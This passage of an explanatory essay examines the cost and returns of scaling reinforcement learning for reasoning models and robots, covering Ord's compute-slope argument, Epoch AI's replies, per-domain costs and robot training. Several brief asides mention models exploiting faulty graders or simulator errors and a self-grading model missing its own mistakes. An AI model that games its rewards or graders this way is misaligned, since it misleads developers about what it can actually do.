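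Imitation lowered scores in other subjects by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. Averaging the updates from both methods at every step avoided most of that loss and gave the best pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, but its pass@1 was lower.

A developer can get a fair idea of whether to spend on more text, demonstrations or a longer RL run by sampling the base model before training. Bansal and colleagues found that the copies with higher pass@k before RL generally had higher pass@k after it. Zhang and colleagues recommend running RL on problems that the model usually fails on the first try but solves within a larger number of tries, and reselecting the problems as the model improves. If a few hundred attempts at the easiest useful version of a task all fail, more text or a few demonstrations will probably help more than a longer run. For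 a problem that nobody has solved, no demonstrations exist, so the developer has to rely on text about related problems and as many attempts as the budget allows.

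## Frontier reasoning models: the price of the next tenfold increase

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and developers use RL to make it good at this. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and its main competitors soon followed. These companies have far more chips than the university groups that ran most of the experiments so far, so they are best placed to run RL for longer.

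At first, AI companies could increase RL compute tenfold while adding little to the total cost of training, because RL used so little compute compared with pretraining. In October 2025, Ord argued that this was about to end. He relied on a few published charts, because the companies keep most of their numbers private.

### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' weights, has given the clearest figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours and post-training, which covers fine-tuning and RL, took 5,000. DeepSeek then made R1-Zero by applying RL directly to the same base model. Khatri and colleagues note that this run used 100,000 GPU-hours, or about $200,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumes.

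OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, but it hasn't said how much it used for either. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a bar chart in which RL used about as much compute as pretraining.

| Model | Compute after pretraining, as a share of pretraining |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 0.2%, all post-training |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75%, RL only |
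| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | More than 10%, all post-training |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 100%, RL only, from a bar chart |

These shares aren't strictly comparable. DeepSeek's are measured in GPU-hours or cost, and a GPU does less arithmetic in an hour of RL than in an hour of pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate long texts, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused.

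Pretraining compute has also grown. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that is about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek would have to triple its RL compute to keep RL's share of training compute the same.

DeepSeek and Xiaomi, both Chinese companies, train specialist models and merge them into one (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026; *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). DeepSeek trains a specialist for each domain, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO, and merges more than ten of them. In the merging step, the final model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant specialist would give each token. DeepSeek does not say how many GPU-hours the specialists took to train. Xiaomi says it improved coding in a later model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, by scaling up post-training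 compute.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta have published no such share for the closed models they released in 2026, Meta's Muse Spark among them.

### Reading the slopes on OpenAI's charts

OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. They showed accuracy rising with RL compute and with inference compute, which the finished model uses to answer a question. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and covered a hundredfold range.

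In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared how accuracy rises with inference compute and with RL compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times more RL compute.

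That figure is rounded. If a hundredfold increase adds 33 points, each tenfold increase adds 16.5, so 60 points take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or a factor of 4,300. In a later OpenAI chart, which covers both o1 and o3 on another version of AIME, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. At that rate, 60 points would take a factor of about 7,400, which is closer to 10,000.

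Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI's o3 matched o1's accuracy with about a third of the tokens, after roughly ten times as much RL. This fits the slopes, because half of a tenfold increase on a log scale is a factor of about three. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on a programming benchmark and a science benchmark. This is weaker evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much RL went into GPT-5, so Ord could say only that the result would fit another tenfold increase.

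He then estimated how much RL would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next:

1. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. Jones's work on Hex and a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both suggest that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training.
3. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many, so it takes six.

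Six tenfold increases would make a training run 1,000,000 times larger. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 graphics processors. Ord calculated that a run a million times larger than that would need a million data centres of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

This estimate is much less certain than the slopes because it converts pretraining compute into inference compute, then inference compute into RL compute, and an error in either conversion changes the exponent. If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference instead of twice as many, the factor would be about 32,000. If the slopes were equal, it would be 1,000. In addition, one of the two sources for the first conversion is a study of small networks playing a board game.

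### Why the same step gets more expensive

The price of a tenfold increase depends on how much of the total RL already uses. If s is RL compute divided by pretraining compute, multiplying RL by ten multiplies total training compute by

(1 + 10s) / (1 + s)

| RL before the increase, as a share of pretraining | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
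| 3.75% | 1.04 | 1.38 | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

On Ord's reading, every row brings the same improvement, equivalent to letting the model write three times as many tokens. This improvement barely increases the training budget in the 1% row but multiplies it by 5.5 in the 100% row, which is Grok 4's apparent level. After that, the budget grows almost as fast as RL compute. Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the training budget. Another millionfold increase would multiply the budget by around a million.

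Ord expected OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to be close to that point. He wrote that a further tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling." By November he had softened this view. His revised preprint *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which has not been peer reviewed, allows for "another jump or two" from a further 10 or 100 times as much RL.

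A tenfold increase in RL can still be worth its cost if the model is used enough. To get the same improvement without more RL, a company has to let its model write three times as many tokens on every question, for as long as customers use it. The extra RL has a one-time cost of 9s, in units of pretraining cost, while tripling the tokens adds twice the model's original lifetime inference bill. If s is 1, RL is cheaper once that original bill exceeds 4.5 times the cost of pretraining. Ord notes that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them. By his numbers, a company with enough customers might reasonably take the 5.5-fold step, though the next one would need an inference bill ten times larger.

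### Replies from Epoch AI and other readers

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts the slopes. Ord had estimated them from a few points on charts whose axis numbers OpenAI had removed. His revised version includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range but adds no points. Slopes also depend on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in compute, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

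If the slope for RL doubled, RL would scale as well as inference, and the millionfold increase in compute would shrink to a thousandfold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its 2024 method could have been improved that much. Epoch AI thinks it plausible, because a company has little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL is a tiny part of its spending. Since o3, developers have probably found better algorithms and built better and more varied tasks. They have also put much of their effort into domains other than mathematics and programming, where progress wouldn't show up on an AIME chart.

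The comparison with inference also leaves out tasks that a model can't solve however long it thinks. When Ord posted his essay online, some readers argued that more thinking helps only up to a plateau, and that RL raises the plateau. One asked whether xAI could have matched Grok 4 by letting the pre-RL version think 100 times longer, as the slopes seem to imply. Ord agreed that RL makes longer thinking productive and said most of its benefit came from this. When Anthropic added reasoning to its Claude Sonnet model, for example, RL improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed length, but the larger gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer. Ord complained that the developer pays for the training once and then for the longer answers every time.

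For a new domain, the readers' objection matters more than the slopes. When o1 solves an AIME problem 33% of the time, extra thinking or extra attempts will often succeed without more RL. But if a model almost never succeeds, RL may be the only way to make longer thinking useful, and we can't estimate how much compute that would take from the trade-off between RL and inference on AIME.

Epoch AI also disputes that inference will stay expensive. It estimates that the price of a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. The decline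 may overstate real progress, because developers often cut prices by training small models to imitate large ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

Cheaper inference also lowers the cost of RL, because generating attempts is a large part of an RL run. A developer whose model generates text at a third of the cost can make nearly three times as many attempts for the same money.

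### One bit for a long attempt

Ord gave a reason to expect poor returns a month before he compared the slopes. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, he compared pretraining's 3 bits of information per token with RL's maximum of one bit for a whole attempt.

Training on longer tasks yields less information per token. In the o1 period, an attempt at a hard mathematics problem might take 10,000 tokens. Ord guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour or two. Training on such tasks would yield at most a millionth of a bit per token, and less if the model's success rate was far from 50%.

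Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Douglas and Bricken, worked out how much less. Suppose the answer is a single token to which the model gives probability p. If training reveals the right answer, as pretraining does, the model gains −log₂ p bits. If training reveals only whether the model's guess was right, it gains on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of the right answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from pass or fail |
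|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |

When a model's probability of answering correctly is above one half, Patel's formulas seem to favour RL. A reader pointed out that the formulas compare the information from one particular answer with an average over all outcomes. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers, seeing the right one gives 1.49 bits on average, while a pass-or-fail score on the most likely one gives 1 bit. So, on average, RL never gains more from a single answer than pretraining does.

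Patel assumes, by analogy with pretraining, that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much compute as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends nearly all its training at rates where an attempt provides almost no information. Rare successes also make the updates erratic, because a batch usually contains none and occasionally contains one that dominates the update. He thinks self-play worked so well because it keeps the success rate near one half, where a score carries the most information.

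Ord acknowledges that counting bits sets only an upper limit on learning, and that much of what pretraining teaches is of little use. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation gives the model a target at every token. If only the number of bits mattered, imitation should easily beat RL.

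Another reader told Ord that the bit-counting argument does not by itself explain why RL's curve is shallower. If RL always needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining for the same learning, its curve on a logarithmic chart would sit further to the right but be just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on.

Ord accepted the point and suggested how that might happen. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the model's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If progress depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

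This would explain a good part of what Ord measured, and it suggests limiting the length of attempts as a remedy. DeepSeek already trains V4's specialists with different length penalties for different levels of reasoning effort. Developers have less room to shorten attempts in a new domain whose tasks require a million tokens.

### What progress in 2026 can tell us

Capabilities kept improving after GPT-5. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. In another analysis that month, Epoch AI put the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

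METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a task can be, in human working hours, for a model to complete it half the time. In January 2026 it put GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. By May it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the longest its tasks can reliably measure.

Ord predicted another jump beyond GPT-5, and his revised version allowed for two, so he was not predicting a quick end to progress. His forecast was about what would follow those jumps and how much it would cost. Ord should have expected rapid progress in 2026 if the companies were making those last cheap increases, and Epoch AI should have expected it if RL had become more efficient.

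A developer could have got the same improvement from ten times more RL, a better algorithm with the same amount of RL, a larger pretraining run, or longer answers. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, because there are no public estimates of how much compute went into the closed models of 2026. If a company increases both pretraining and RL tenfold, its whole budget grows tenfold but RL's share stays the same, so RL doesn't become the main expense.

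To settle the question, a developer would have to publish the RL compute of at least two versions of a model with the same pretraining, and their accuracy at the same number of tokens. OpenAI's o3 chart came close, but it gave only relative compute. It also covered a single mathematics benchmark, so even an updated chart wouldn't show how much compute RL needs in a domain the company hasn't tried.

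### The cost of adding one domain

For a small model, the compute for one new domain costs little. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports spending about $1,700 to train a model to do deep research, which means searching many sources and writing a report. That total covered 750 GPU-hours of RL on older A100 chips, 3 GPU-hours of fine-tuning, and $180 of calls to other companies' models. An earlier project, DR Tulu, spent more than $30,000 on the same kind of training.

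The cheaper run matched DR Tulu's average on three benchmarks after 140 steps, while DR Tulu took 1,900. Its developers scored reports against rubrics built from the evidence a good answer should contain. After about one pass through the 9,000 tasks, further training didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. Longer training helped again only after the developers doubled the pool to 18,000 tasks, and the average then rose just 1.1 points, from 68.3 to 69.4, by step 280.

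The cost of a successful run does not include the failed runs before it. Verma's guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), estimates that training a model with 4 billion parameters on a checkable task takes about 28 hours on one H100 chip. It warns that the first one to three runs will fail and advises adding 20% to 30% to the budget. Testing can take nearly as long as training when a task involves many exchanges with a computer. One round of tests takes about 72 times as long as a training step, which adds 40% to 70% to the run.

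Verma also found that RL reliably helped a 14-billion-parameter model on only one of the programming sets in the guide, a collection of 4,578 hard tasks. Two well-known sets of easy problems gave tiny gains. A developer entering a new domain therefore needs thousands of tasks at the right difficulty and has to replace them as the model improves.

Each task also needs a grader. In mathematics and programming, a program can do this, but many domains have no answer key. For V4, DeepSeek wrote rubrics and had the model being trained grade attempts against them, using RL to improve its grading as well. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small amount of human annotation. But it is risky, because a model that grades itself may miss its own mistakes. The video model in *Wan-R1* that learned to move smoothly along the wrong path also had an AI judge.

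How the bill divides between tasks and chips depends on how far the developer has already scaled RL. Suppose a company with a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro spends a tenth of its pretraining compute on RL and splits it equally among ten domains. Each domain gets about 10^23 FLOP. If a chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that comes to about $135,000. Five thousand tasks that each take an expert one hour at $50 would cost $250,000, so people would cost more than chips. If RL instead used as much compute as pretraining, each domain would get ten times as much, and the chips would cost $1.35 million. (Real runs use chips less efficiently, so the true compute bill would be higher in both cases.)

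In the second situation, the company should be willing to pay much more for each task. Mechanize, which builds training environments (the tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the graders), argues that good environments are scarcer than chips. It has a financial interest in that conclusion because it sells environments to AI developers. The results from *DEEPRUBRIC* and Verma fit the argument, but only for small models. Environments cost very little where software can generate tasks and check the answers, as with Manufactoria puzzles. Mechanize's claim is more convincing for long office or engineering tasks, where someone has to recreate the work setting and decide what counts as a good result.

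A shortage of training environments may also have made RL look worse than it is. When RL used few chips, adding chips was easier than building environments, so developers may have trained for too long on too few environments. One of Ord's readers expected the slope to improve once companies increased spending on both chips and environments.

### Whether broad training will spare the separate runs

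All of this assumes that every domain needs its own RL, but Douglas expects skills to generalise as developers train on a wider range of tasks, so that a model can do new kinds of work without a separate environment for each. Something like this happened in pretraining, where one model trained on text on many subjects replaced many models built for single language tasks.

Ord suspects the opposite, suggesting in the Oxford Martin essay that RL is good at producing great depth in a narrow task but poor at producing breadth. DeepMind hoped that its Atari agents would carry skills from one game to another, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn the next. A program could be superhuman at Go but unable to play noughts and crosses. However, those programs had no pretraining, so they had no general knowledge for separate skills to build on.

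*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* offers a way to reconcile the two views. It argues that pretraining doesn't generalise very far either, and only appears to because the text covers such an enormous variety of tasks. RL might look just as general if its tasks were varied enough, but someone would have to supply that variety, which may take a very large number of environments.

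The evidence from smaller models is mixed. In experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, RL on other domains helped with mathematics, programming and science, but did little for logic puzzles. In 2026, DeepSeek and Xiaomi still trained a specialist model for each domain. DeepSeek also dropped the stage that used RL to train one model on mixed tasks, and says that merging specialists avoids the loss of performance such mixing often causes. These choices suggest that broad RL was not yet good enough to make specialists unnecessary. They don't refute Douglas, since neither company was testing whether a model could manage a domain that had no specialist.

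Broad training could save a lot of compute even if it generalizes less than Douglas hopes. If it raises the success rate in a domain the model hasn't trained on from one in a million to one in a thousand, the first success takes a thousandth as many attempts, and an unaffordable run may become routine. The developer would still need tasks and a grader for the new domain. Developers could easily measure whether current models get this kind of head start by sampling a few thousand attempts in a domain they left out of training, but they haven't published such results.

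## Robots and slow tasks: experience that more chips do not speed up

A developer can sample a few thousand attempts at a mathematics problem in minutes by spreading them over more chips. A robot that takes 200 seconds to make an espresso would need a week of nonstop work to make 3,000 attempts, and faster chips would hardly shorten that. Douglas's claim is about compute, so it leaves out domains limited mainly by how long attempts take in the physical world.

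Some tasks that don't involve robots are also slow. A bacterial culture takes days to grow, and a company can't tell whether a sales campaign worked until customers have had time to buy. A program that takes a person a week to write is different, because a model may be able to write and test it in an hour.

### How long the experience would take

The Craftax program trained on 135 billion frames. One robot collecting 20 frames a second would need about 214 years of nonstop work to match that. Using a thousand robots would cut the time to 78 days, but the total would still be 1.9 million robot-hours. If every robot needed a supervisor at the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its Minecraft players, supervision alone would cost about $37 million. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists the hours in three robot datasets, and the largest, AgiBot, contains 2,976.

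A different algorithm might need far less experience. DreamerV3 found diamonds in its version of Minecraft within 58 days' worth of play, partly by using more compute on each step.

Extra robots don't help when each round of learning has to wait for the last one. Suppose a task lasts a week, and the model must finish one set of attempts and learn from it before starting the next. However many copies run in parallel,

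training time = number of updates × length of one attempt

If each update took a week, a thousand updates would take 19 years. The 140 updates in *DEEPRUBRIC* would take 2.7 years, and the roughly 7,400 in the longest run by Khatri and colleagues would take 142 years.

Developers can loosen this limit in a few ways. They can start a new set of attempts every day, which fits a thousand updates into less than three years, but then the model always learns from the decisions of an older version of itself. They can also make fewer updates and use more copies for each, though this has diminishing returns, as it did for OpenAI Five. If an intermediate score predicts the final result well, the model can learn before the week is over, but developers have to find such a score, and for a sales campaign it may not exist.

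### A robot hand trained in simulation

Training in simulation can avoid the wait for real-world experience. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained a controller for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation, then used it on a real hand with a real cube. Training took roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, which a thousand real hands would have needed 13 years to collect. Those hands would also have kept breaking. The engineers had to redesign parts of the real hand because its tendons wore out.

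When the engineers sent the same commands to the simulated hand and the real one, the joints ended up in visibly different positions. On the real hand, a finger bent first at the joint nearer the palm, whereas the simulated finger bent at both joints together. The engineers added virtual tendons and pulleys to the simulation and adjusted them to match recordings of the real hand, which improved performance significantly.

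Akkaya and colleagues couldn't remove every difference between simulation and reality, so they also trained the hand in many different simulations. Their method, automatic domain randomization, varies the physics and appearance of the simulated world, and widens the variation as training goes on. A policy that works in many slightly wrong simulations is more likely to work in reality. The network also had a memory, and they found signs that it adjusted to the particular hand and cube.

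The real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when the scramble took 15 rotations to undo, and 20% of the time for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. It had learned its finger movements without human demonstrations, but existing software supplied the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle. The hand also only had to turn the top face, after flipping the cube to bring the right face up.

Simulation therefore turned a shortage of robot time into a need for compute and engineering. It also makes first successes easier to reach, because a simulator tracks the position of every object, which can be used to reward small steps towards the goal. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) uses such dense rewards to train a robot with no recorded data, because successes may at first be too rare to learn from.

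Simulation depends on knowing the rules of the domain well enough to program them. The rules of Go are exact, but friction between a finger and a plastic cube is harder to model, and nobody can write an accurate simulator of how customers will respond to a new product.

### A few hundred attempts on real robots

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots, used RL on real robots. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. They started from a 4-billion-parameter model that could already process images and text, then trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many kinds of robot and on further demonstrations of each target task.

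The RL stage works in rounds:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or failure. In some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The value function marks each recorded action as good or bad. Suppose it expects 1,000 more steps, and 50 steps later it expects 930. The robot has got 70 steps closer in 50, so the advantage is +20.
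4. The model trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label saying which is which. Corrections by people always count as good.
5. On the next attempt, the robot runs with the "good" label switched on.

The paper gives the number of attempts but not the robot-hours, so the hours below assume that every attempt lasted the full time limit for success.

| Task | Attempts | Robot-hours | Change from the demonstration-trained model |
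|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 600 over two rounds, no corrections | 33 | 50% more successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry | 737, including 287 with corrections | 102 | Over twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |
| Making espresso | 843, including 429 with corrections | 47 | Over twice as many successes per hour, about half the failures |
| Assembling boxes | 1,920 over two rounds, including 720 with corrections | 320 | Twice as many successes per hour |

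These figures are rough. Amin and colleagues also describe the tasks as lasting 5 to 15 minutes, and at 15 minutes per attempt the boxes would have taken 480 hours. Either total is far below 1.9 million. The model could also learn from one or two rounds of new experience, whereas the earlier calculation assumed a thousand. Two rounds of a week-long task would take two weeks if the developer had hundreds of robots.

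Box assembly had the longest time limit and was the slowest task to improve. The robot assembled fewer boxes per hour after the first round of RL than before it, and improved only after the second. A developer who stopped after one round would have concluded that RL made the robot slower.

Chips were a small part of the expense. The peer-reviewed version of Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) gives an average of about 200 GPU-hours per round, or $400 at $2 an hour. Under the table's assumption, a round of box assembly took up to 160 robot-hours, or up to $3,200 for one supervisor per robot at $20 an hour. Ten times as many chips would have shortened training by a few hours without reducing robot time.

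What the robot learned on its own is hard to separate from what people taught it. In T-shirt folding, two rounds without corrections still improved the model, and leaving out the robot's own attempts made the results worse. In a stricter test that required folding a shirt with the collar facing up, the robot succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. Amin and colleagues say this needed no corrections, but the appendix to the 2025 version of their paper lists 658 corrected attempts for this experiment. People also labeled the results and reset the scene between attempts.

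### Has a comparable robot learned from scratch?

The real-world systems that match this one all relied on pretraining or human help. *RL Token* (2026) reports that earlier systems typically trained a small control network from random weights, but that network received its images through a pretrained vision model, and people supplied demonstrations and corrections. With that help, robots learned quickly. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL, which also relies on human interventions, reached near-perfect success in 1 to 2.5 hours, while RL-100 took an average of 12.1 hours of robot attempts per task. A review, *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), finds that robots can surpass their demonstrators within hours, but on a single task.

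An earlier project, QT-Opt, used more than 580,000 real grasps to train robots to pick up objects, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026). That is nearly a thousand times as many attempts as the T-shirt folder made, for a much shorter task. The comparison is loose because the two projects had different goals and starting points.

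Learning from scratch to make espresso would be far harder than learning to grasp. Physical Intelligence's robot receives 50 commands a second, or 10,000 in 200 seconds of work. An untrained network would have to pick up the coffee holder, fill it, press the grounds, lock it into the machine and serve the cup before it received its first reward. The developers acknowledge that their robot explores little beyond what it has already learned and relies on randomness and human corrections to find anything new.

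### Learned simulators

If nobody can program a simulator, a network may be able to learn one from recordings. Dreamer 4, the Minecraft-playing program in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, practised only inside a simulator learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play.

In 1,000 hour-long test games, it made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. A model that started from a pretrained vision-language model and only imitated the players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Practice inside the learned simulator helped most with the hardest items. Recordings can replace live experience to some extent, at least in a game where people have already recorded the whole task.

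The predictions were good enough for a person to complete 14 of 16 small tasks inside the simulator, such as placing blocks or riding a boat. But the simulator's memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. An agent trained there may learn to exploit these errors, as other models did with faulty graders, and more practice in the same simulator would make this worse. Dreamer 4's training penalizes straying from the human players' behaviour, which reduces the risk but also limits how much the agent can discover.

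A learned simulator turns robot time into compute, but it may save less time than expected. Dreamer 4's simulator produces about 21 frames a second on one H100 chip, roughly the speed of the game. At that rate, one chip would take 204 years to generate 135 billion frames, and a thousand chips would take 74 days. (Generating many games at once on each chip would probably be faster.) Unlike robots, chips don't need supervisors or replacement tendons, and a developer can rent thousands of them. But a week-long task would still take a week in a simulator that runs in real time. To shorten it, the simulator would have to skip the uneventful hours and still account for what changed during them.

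Robots have already trained in learned simulators on short tasks. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) adapted a video simulator to each task with 100 recorded attempts, which took about four hours on eight H100 chips. RL in the simulator then took 25 to 35 hours per task. The real-world tests were putting a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. HIL-SERL's robots learned their tasks in a tenth of that time by practising in the real world, so for short tasks the advantage of a learned simulator may be that nobody has to watch the robot or reset the scene.

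Researchers can also use videos that don't record anyone's actions. Dreamer 4's predictions were nearly as accurate when it was given the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video as when it was given all of them, by two measures of image quality. After separate training on robot videos, the simulator let people steer an imagined robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl. Nobody used it to train a real robot, so the test doesn't show whether its predictions are accurate enough for that.

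### Using old experience again

Physical Intelligence's robots learned from a few hundred attempts partly because each round used all the data collected for the task so far, including failures. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) advises developers to keep data from every attempt for this reason, and to use RL on working robots only when they can run many attempts safely.

Developers can make up for some of the missing experience with compute by training for longer on the same recordings. But the recordings show only the results of actions already taken. If the improved policy selects a different action, the value function has to estimate the result, and its estimate may be too high. More training on the same data can't correct that error, but a single real attempt might.

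An algorithm that works well with unlimited experience may be a poor choice when experience is scarce. OpenAI Five used PPO with a constant supply of new games. When Amin and colleagues gave the same T-shirt data to a version of PPO, they had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable, and it performed far worse than their own method.

Old experience is even more useful if it carries over to new tasks and robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own announcement, reports that one general model matched models trained for individual tasks. It also reports that the model folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry data, though it had laundry data from other robots. This suggests that some experience may not have to be collected again for each new robot, but it doesn't show that robots can learn a new kind of task without new experience.

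### Short tasks as practice for long ones

A model may not need to practise week-long tasks. If it could learn the necessary skills from one-hour tasks, a thousand successive updates would take 42 days. Compute would matter again, because the developer could run many short tasks in parallel without waiting long for each result.

Dreamer 4 provides some evidence that short tasks can add up to a long one. It learned 20 short tasks in Minecraft, such as gathering a material or making a tool, then followed a fixed list of prompts to move from one to the next. Finding a diamond this way worked even though it takes people about 24,000 actions, far more than fit into Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds of memory. But people wrote the list, and Dreamer 4 reached the diamond in only 0.7% of attempts, compared with over 90% for the stone pickaxe.

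Small failure rates also compound, as in the earlier 20-step example. A model that gets each one-hour piece right 95% of the time would complete a 40-hour job only 13% of the time. The real rate could be lower if the model fails to keep the pieces consistent, as Motwani and colleagues saw with chained problems.

Some mistakes also have no effect until later. A salesperson who promises too much may do well in every one-hour exercise and lose the customer a month afterwards. Training on short exercises would reward that behaviour, and more of them would reinforce it. The developer would need either an early sign of the later failure or some experience of the full task.

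Robot tasks are still short by these standards. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a memory system that let its robots handle tasks longer than ten minutes. That work does not show whether skills learned over ten minutes would hold up over a week.

Testing for this would be much quicker than training on the long task, because the attempts can all run at once. A developer could train a model on short tasks, then start 1,000 copies on the week-long task. A week later, the results would give the model's success rate to within about three percentage points.
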